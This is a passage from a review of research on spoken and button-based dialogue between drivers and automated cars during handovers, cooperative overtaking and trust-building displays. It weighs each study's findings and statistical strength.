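In the first round of free handovers, 85% consisted of an announcement and a confirmation, with no information about the road. After participants had used the four protocols, only 30% did. They had either learned what they could talk about or guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. In the last round, they used open questions more than any other method, and nobody chose to read anything back.

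The protocol affected drivers' steering after the handover, but not how their speed changed. In the first five seconds, the car moved sideways faster after checklist questions than after read-back or open questions, which suggests more drifting and correcting. Clark, Stanton and Revell suggest that drivers had been searching the traffic for answers. If so, the protocol that made drivers look around most also made their steering less steady. The evidence is modest, because the overall test only just reached significance (*p* = 0.042) and the reported effect sizes imply that it used data from about 30 of the 40 drivers.

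### Eight ways to talk through a handover

Clark, Large and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying interaction types and functionality for automated vehicle virtual assistants*, went back to the recordings of the last free round, which contained 120 handovers. They labelled each remark by its function, such as stating a fact, asking a question, giving an instruction or acknowledging something. A cluster analysis, which groups similar cases, then produced four styles for each role:

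| Role | Style | Share of handovers | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over | Information Desk | 39.2% | Describes the road, unprompted or in reply to questions |
| | Supervisor | 32.5% | Says when and how to take over, with a few key facts |
| | Interrogator | 17.5% | Quizzes the other person |
| | Converser | 10.8% | Mixes all of these |
| Taking over | Coordinator | 35.0% | Acknowledges information and says when ready |
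| | Perceiver | 26.7% | Reports what they can see |
| | Inquirer | 24.2% | Asks about the road or the next step |
| | Silent Receiver | 14.2% | Says little except "ready" |

The Interrogator comes closest to monitoring, and the Perceiver comes closest to a driver who contributes facts. Only three of the 21 handovers with an Interrogator paired it with a Perceiver. One reason may be that when people quizzed each other in the free rounds, they usually asked about hands and feet on the controls rather than the traffic.

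Clark, Large and colleagues suggest that a car could identify its driver's style and provide a matching assistant, such as an Information Desk for an Inquirer. Their data offer little support for this. The styles paired up about as often as expected by chance (a chi-squared test on the published counts gives *p* ≈ 0.5). The analysis also classified handovers rather than drivers, so the same driver might ask several questions at one handover and stay silent at the next.

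Longer conversations delayed the takeover. The number of turns correlated strongly with the time from the first word to the change of control (*r* = 0.84). The median handover had four turns and took 13.5 seconds. A quarter lasted more than 22 seconds, and the slowest took 72. Handovers in the Information Desk style took a median of 19 seconds, about twice as long as those in the other styles.

### When the car asks the questions

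In these experiments, the "car" was a person who had just been watching the road and could understand any reply. *An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control* (Politis, Langdon and colleagues, 2018) tested similar protocols between a simulated automated car and drivers of widely varying ages. One of the four designs gave only a countdown. The others used dialogue to improve situation awareness, by having drivers answer questions about the driving or repeat information about it. In one version, visual and tactile cues supported the repetition.

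Drivers accepted the countdown most readily, then the questions. They liked repetition least, even with the extra cues. Acceptance is a poor measure of safety, as the comments about the countdown in the earlier study show, but it still matters because a driver who finds a dialogue tiresome will hurry through it or switch it off.

Repeating the car's message is also weak evidence that the driver understands it, since a driver can say "motorcycle on the left" without looking up from a film. Answers to questions are better evidence, and in Politis and colleagues' ranking, questions annoy people less than repetition does.

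A car could reduce the annoyance further by giving all the information first and then asking a single question about the most important hazard. Most complaints about the checklists concerned having to confirm every item, not the information itself. People who designed their own handovers also tended to give all the information first and check only afterwards, if at all. None of these studies tested a single-question version. A test would need to measure steering as well as acceptance, given the drifting after checklist questions.

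### Lending the car a pair of eyes

A driver can also help without taking over. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019), in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving*, distinguish a change of control from "shared control", in which driver and car steer together continuously, and from "cooperation", in which the driver helps briefly while the car keeps driving. Cooperation suits dialogue better because the driver doesn't have to steer while talking.

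Walch, Sieber and colleagues tested an early version in *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016). Their 32 participants watched videos in a simulated car that drove itself at 80 km/h on a country road. When a broken-down vehicle blocked the lane, the car announced an unidentified obstacle, slowed down and asked what to do. Depending on the trial, the driver could tell it to turn off the road before the obstacle, tell it to pass on the left, or take over. If the driver didn't choose, the car asked them to take over, and if they still did nothing, it stopped.

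The explanation was one-way and very short, but the driver's choice added what the car's sensors could not detect, such as whether an obstacle was a breakdown, an accident or a badly parked car. In some trials, the suggested turning was closed to traffic, so a driver who simply agreed would have broken the law. Participants felt comfortable choosing, reported that they assessed the situation first, and handled every situation safely. However, the researchers had warned them that some suggestions might be illegal, and drivers without that warning might check less carefully.

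In *Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019), the driver had to supply information that a simulated Level 4 car could not detect, because a slower vehicle ahead blocked its view of oncoming traffic. The car asked, "Would you like to overtake?" The driver, who had been doing a memory task on a touchscreen, checked the road and pressed a button to approve the manoeuvre. The car then pulled out. If it then detected an oncoming vehicle, it returned to its lane and explained why. The driver could also cancel the manoeuvre.

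The car therefore acted on the driver's answer only while it could still cancel the manoeuvre, which makes a wrong answer much less dangerous. The 32 participants preferred this to overtaking manually. In the main part of the experiment, each participant tried both holding the button down until the car had changed lanes and just tapping it. Holding was safer because people could cancel faster by lifting a finger than by tapping again.

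Most participants checked the traffic before approving, but they looked less in the rear-view mirror in more complex situations. The driver behind the lorry made a similar mistake and missed a motorcycle coming up from behind. Walch, Woide and colleagues conclude that the car should track where drivers look before it acts on their approval. The car could also ask drivers only about the part of the road it cannot see, and use its rear sensors, if they are working, to check for traffic behind it.

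Sometimes neither the car nor the driver can see past the vehicle in front. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen et al. gave 27 people in a Level 4 simulator a "Sneak Peek" function, which let them shift the car sideways for a better view before deciding whether to accept an overtake. The driver can then gather evidence before answering, rather than having to guess or refuse.

### Evidence that the driver can check

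KoFFI, a German research project led by Bosch, simulated driving in fog, where the driver could see only a few metres but the car could safely overtake a tractor using radar or lidar. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Safely on the road as a man-machine team*, eight out of ten drivers called off the manoeuvre if the car gave no explanation. The project therefore gave its assistant a speech dialogue and a display. The driver can reject the assistant's suggestions unless a crash is imminent, in which case a "guardian angel" function stops the car.

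An explanation may not be enough to change the driver's mind. In *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) put 28 drivers in a simulated Level 4 car with 50 metres of visibility. The car tried to overtake a slower vehicle four times, and drivers could stop each attempt by braking. Half the drivers had a display showing the road and nearby vehicles from above. Half of those with the display and half of those without it met oncoming traffic, making four groups of seven.

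Drivers who had the display and met oncoming traffic could see a vehicle appear on the screen and then emerge from the fog when expected. They rejected 18% of the overtakes, or about 5 out of 28. The other three groups rejected 68% on average. Drivers who had the display but met no oncoming traffic did no better than those without a display and trusted the car less.

This makes sense because an empty lane on a screen looks the same whether the road is clear or the radar has failed. The display also showed the vehicle ahead, which drivers could check for themselves, but this did not reassure them about oncoming traffic. They needed evidence that the car could detect oncoming traffic, because their safety depended on it.

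All the drivers had also read beforehand that the car's radar worked in any visibility, and had answered a question to confirm that they understood. Most of the groups still rejected most of the overtakes. Drivers can evidently understand a statement about the car without trusting it enough to accept an overtake, even in a simulator. On a quiet stretch of road, a car could announce vehicles before they come into view, so that the driver can check its predictions before the car needs to overtake. This would require only the driver's attention, and may help more than telling the driver more about the radar.

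With seven drivers per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The test of whether the display worked better with traffic gave *p* = 0.04 for rejections. Woide and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain the difference because drivers in both display groups looked at the screen about equally, but they had usable eye-tracking data from only eight people. The car was right every time, so fewer rejections were an improvement, but the study can't show whether drivers would have caught a faulty radar.

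Buttons can also give people a say. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports an experiment with 36 passengers in a virtual-reality Level 5 car. An "Inform" button told the car to be more cautious, or to creep forward if it had stopped. An "Intervene" button reversed its decision, so it stopped if it was driving and drove on if it was stopping. Everyone took three rides, first with neither buttons nor explanations, then with buttons alone, and finally with buttons and one-way explanations by text or voice.

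The 17 people who liked the buttons gave higher trust ratings than the other 19 (5.0 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.047). Avgousti reports that the buttons significantly increased trust among people who viewed them positively, but measured trust only after the last ride, when everyone had buttons. People who already trusted the car may have liked its buttons more. Trust did not differ significantly between spoken and written explanations.

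The buttons let the passenger communicate very little to the car. Pressing "Inform" slows the car but doesn't indicate what the passenger has seen. Pressing "Intervene" is riskier, because if the car is braking for a blocked road, it will then ignore the obstacle. As the earlier comparison of the lane closure and the pedestrian showed, a car should require much stronger evidence to drive on than to slow down.

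### How many seconds a dialogue costs

The free handovers between pairs of drivers give a rough estimate of how long each turn takes. Clark, Large and colleagues report an average of 4.6 seconds, including the time to press the button and take control. In the middle half of handovers, the time per turn was between 3.0 and 5.5 seconds.

| Exchange | Fast pace (3.0 s per turn) | Average pace (4.6 s) | Slow pace (5.5 s) |
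|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 3 s | 5 s | 6 s |
| Question, answer and check | 9 s | 14 s | 17 s |
| Six turns | 18 s | 28 s | 33 s |

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 380 metres during the average three-turn exchange. These exchanges were slower than ordinary conversation because people handing over a car packed several facts into a turn, sometimes looked around before replying, and were in no hurry. Clark, Stanton and Revell cite an earlier experiment in which the car simply asked drivers to take over, with no time limit. Those drivers needed a median of 4.6 seconds and at most 26.

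The experiments described so far gave drivers very different amounts of time:

| Takeover or decision | Time available | Complete turns at the average pace |
|---|---|---|
| Real cars that warned just before leaving the lane | 0.5 s | 0 |
| Scripted agents at Virginia Tech (2022) | 4.5 s | 0 |
| Average urgent takeover in a review of 25 studies | 6.4 s | 1 |
| Wang's later experiment | 12 s | 2 |
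| Wiehr and colleagues' roadworks, after the beep | 15 s | 3 |
| Walch, Sieber and colleagues' obstacle | 18 s | 3 |
| Wiehr and colleagues' roadworks, with advance notice | 30 s | 6 |

An urgent takeover leaves time for at most one short message. Even a three-turn exchange at the pace of ordinary conversation would leave the driver almost no time to steer. Fifteen seconds is enough in theory, but a driver who answers slowly or asks the car to repeat something would run out of time. A real system would also need time to recognize speech and compose its replies.

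A car can sometimes give the driver more time to decide by slowing down. Walch, Sieber and colleagues' car gave its first alert 200 metres from the obstacle, which it would have reached in 9 seconds at a steady 80 km/h. Slowing to 40 km/h gave the driver 18 seconds. The alert took 4 of those, leaving 14 for the car to present the options and the driver to choose. Braking that hard on a busy motorway could cause a rear-end collision, so this works only when traffic allows.

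Planned takeovers leave far more time for dialogue, because the car can know minutes in advance that it has to hand over at a motorway exit or at the edge of its operating area. Clark, Large and colleagues recommend four to six turns lasting 14 to 22 seconds in total, ending with a clear instruction to take control. A strict 22-second limit would have cut short a quarter of their participants' handovers. A car at 100 km/h would have to start the dialogue two kilometres before the handover to give even the slowest pair time to finish, which is easy to arrange for a mapped exit but not for a sensor failure.

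Fog is an intermediate case because it may thicken gradually. Clark, Large and colleagues suggest the Supervisor's brief, directive style for such a case. A car that detects worsening visibility could begin the dialogue while its sensors still work well, and switch to a plain takeover request if the sensors deteriorate faster than expected.

Decisions that can wait need no time limit. In *Cooperative Overtaking*, for example, the car could stay behind the slow vehicle until the driver approved the manoeuvre.
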